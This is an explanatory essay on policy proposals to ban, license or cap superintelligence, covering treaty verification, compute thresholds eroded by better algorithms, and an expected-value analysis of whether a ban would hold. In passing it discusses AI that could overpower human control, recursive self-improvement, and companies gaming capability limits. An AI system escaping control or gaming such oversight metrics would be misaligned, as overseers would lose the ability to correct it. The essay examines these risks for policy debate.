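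The drafters accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret, and that a narrow legal mandate and shared control would limit abuse.

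This reply is stronger for people who expect superintelligence soon, because they are comparing a new inspection agency with a possible dictatorship. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly, with many competing companies, would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against something unlikely. The strength of the reply also depends on what has to be inspected. Inspecting a few hundred data centres is much less intrusive than inspecting laptops, but it would be enough to enforce a ban only as long as dangerous training needs large data centres.

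### Whether rivals would cheat

Marcus says that a permanent ban by one country is "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". MIRI's drafters largely agree. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The Sanders–Casar bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would begin without waiting for one.

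Miotti thinks an agreement is realistic because no country gains from a machine that could overpower its own security forces. He compares it to the limits governments have placed on the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalries. In an earlier essay, *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), he used the treaty that protects the ozone layer by banning CFCs as his example. That ban was easier to keep because companies had substitutes to sell. A few workshops that cheated could also do only a little damage, whereas a single successful violation of a superintelligence ban might be enough to cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

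A leader's temptation to cheat on a ban would depend on what they believe about superintelligence. If all leaders thought it would kill everyone, including its makers, they would have no more reason to build it than to release a mirror bacterium. A leader who believes, as Trump does, that the winner of the race wins everything has a strong reason to cheat and to suspect others of cheating. A treaty could therefore be stable only if governments agreed about the danger, or at least were unsure they could control what they built.

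Verification can help governments that are willing to accept a ban but suspect others of cheating. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so it is easier to detect than germ weapons research. But MIRI's proposed treaty would leave the chips in existence, and its drafters acknowledge that a country that openly broke it might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more, but people would also lose the AI they use now.

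Under the treaty's military clause, a threat to bomb a data centre might deter a small country, but against a country with nuclear weapons it would either be a bluff or risk a nuclear war. The drafters hope that clear rules would make such attacks less likely by giving governments other ways to settle a dispute first.

### What people would give up

MIRI's drafters admit that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, and hurting companies and financial markets. The largest harm may be impossible to measure. If a more capable AI would have found a cure for a common cancer, a 20-year ban would leave people to die without it, and nobody would know which deaths the ban had caused. Crawford makes a similar complaint about nuclear power.

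Supporters of a ban answer that people would keep the models they already have, which industry is still learning to use, and that researchers could go on building specialised tools for medicine and science. They add that a delay would postpone most of the benefits, whereas extinction would end them permanently. This second argument offers little to people who are ill now. The first depends partly on whether narrow tools can do most of what people want from a superintelligence, which is hard to settle. There is no good substitute if the most valuable discoveries need general reasoning, but if narrow tools are enough, people will lose little by giving up superintelligence, as drug makers found with mirror bacteria.

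The drafters also considered whether better defences would make a ban unnecessary. They expect AI to help attackers with at least one weapon, perhaps biological, that is cheap to use and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, attackers could be ahead for a time.

### How better algorithms weaken computing limits

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. MIRI uses an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit models as capable as those that took 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start (3⁵ = 243). To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than half the level at which monitoring now begins.

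The rule about chips would weaken just as fast. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what took 16 of them when the treaty began. Some estimates of progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year, which would shorten the two and a half years to about one and a half. A single invention can also cause a jump. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven.

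In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that make computing limits look even weaker. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable in the world when released. Outside estimates of the number of operations had usually been too high. A law that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of these models, and a regulator relying on outside estimates would not have known which ones it covered.

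Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Monitoring chips would therefore slow that search as well as limit the final training run. But Kaplan's figures support the drafters' view that a limit on operations cannot last by itself. It needs a ban on some research or a threshold that keeps falling, and a falling threshold would eventually reach ordinary computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Miotti concludes that governments have only a few years in which they could still enforce a ban.

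### Licences, delays and limits on capability

Tegmark signed the call for a prohibition, but the policy he describes is closer to licensing. In his debate with Ball, he compared it to the rules for medicines, where a company has to convince a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it. The government would set a safety standard, without needing to define superintelligence, and would refuse a licence to any company that could not show it would control its system.

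Anthony Aguirre, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, has proposed wording for such a rule. Narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier could go ahead. Developers could build anything more intelligent, general and autonomous only after proving to "a capable independent authority" that they could control it. Marcus prefers this to the Sanders–Casar ban because it gives companies a reason to do safety research. Under a permanent ban, a company that solved the problem would still have to persuade Congress to change the law.

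A licence for AI would have to come earlier than one for a drug. Regulators can let a company make a new drug and try it on a few hundred volunteers, because a bad result will harm only those volunteers. A superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as a company ran it, so the company would need permission before training it, when regulators would have the least evidence about how it would behave. If nobody could meet the standard, the licence would amount to a ban. If the regulator depended on the companies for its expertise, it might approve systems too easily.

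In November Casar said that a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Days earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Such a law would be difficult to write because engineers already use AI for much of their work, and it would have to specify how much AI help to allow.

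The AI Futures Project does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. The group wants to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed movable limits on how far AI models could exceed human ability. AI companies would agree on the limits, and could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never have superintelligence than lose human control.

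Such an agreement needs a metric that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if it improves to one in five, its perplexity drops to 5. Because better models score lower, the limit would be a minimum permitted perplexity. Perplexity is easy to measure and, unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in algorithms.

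Kaplan published Anthropic's scores four days later and offered to work with OpenAI, but he had several objections. Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily game it. Limiting it would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at planning or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so dangerous abilities might keep growing while the limit held. Companies could also leave a voluntary agreement, and each would be tempted to if it thought a competitor was about to pass the limit.

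### How likely a ban must be to hold

People who agree about the dangers can still disagree about a ban because they differ over how likely it is to work. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if people rely on protection alone. A ban that holds lowers it to 2%, and some risk remains because someone might still misuse existing AI or build a superintelligence in secret. A ban that fails raises it to 15%, because careful developers stopped and less careful ones continued.

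Let *h* be the chance that the ban holds. The risk with a ban is 2*h* + 15(1 − *h*), or 15 − 13*h*, in percentage points. This is lower than 10 when *h* is more than 5/13, or about 38%. On these numbers, a ban can be the better choice even if it is more likely to fail than to hold.

If a ban also means losing benefits of AI, it must be more likely to hold to be worthwhile. Suppose the loss is as bad as three more percentage points of catastrophe risk, and that people lose the benefits whether or not the ban holds. The ban is then better only if 18 − 13*h* is less than 10, where *h* is its chance of holding, so *h* must exceed 8/13, or about 62%. If people lose the benefits only while the ban holds, *h* must exceed 50%.

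Each row below changes the assumptions named and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Required chance that the ban holds | Required chance, counting lost benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 38% | 62% |
| Protection alone leaves a 5% risk | 77% | 100% |
| A ban that holds leaves a 5% risk | 50% | 80% |
| A failed ban leaves a 10% risk, the same as protection alone | Any chance | 38% |
| A failed ban leaves a 25% risk | 65% | 78% |
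| All three risks are ten times smaller | 38% | A ban is never better |

Experts disagree most about the risk without a ban. In a 2023 survey of researchers that MIRI's drafters cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10–25%. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain. Someone who put the risk at 95% with protection alone and 97% after a failed ban would, even after counting the lost benefits, support a ban that had only a 6% chance of holding. Ball thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, so he is nearer the last row of the table, where the benefits lost to a ban outweigh any reduction in risk. Fire insurers could estimate risk by counting past cases, but none of these figures was produced that way.

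People disagree almost as much about what happens when a ban fails. MIRI's drafters think that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, because people would use the time to study AI and prepare, so a ban that collapsed might still leave the world safer than no ban. Critics expect the work to move to secret projects with fewer outside checks, and a sudden collapse could set off a race among countries that had kept their chips. In the table's figures that leave out lost benefits, increasing the risk after a failed ban from 10% to 25% raises the required chance from almost nothing to 65%.

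The chance that a ban would hold also depends on which countries join and how soon. MIRI itself estimates that a ban in the United States alone would probably fail, because Chinese companies would soon catch up. A treaty that included inspections and every major power would have a much better chance, but no government has agreed to one. That chance also falls each year that better algorithms make the forbidden training easier to hide.
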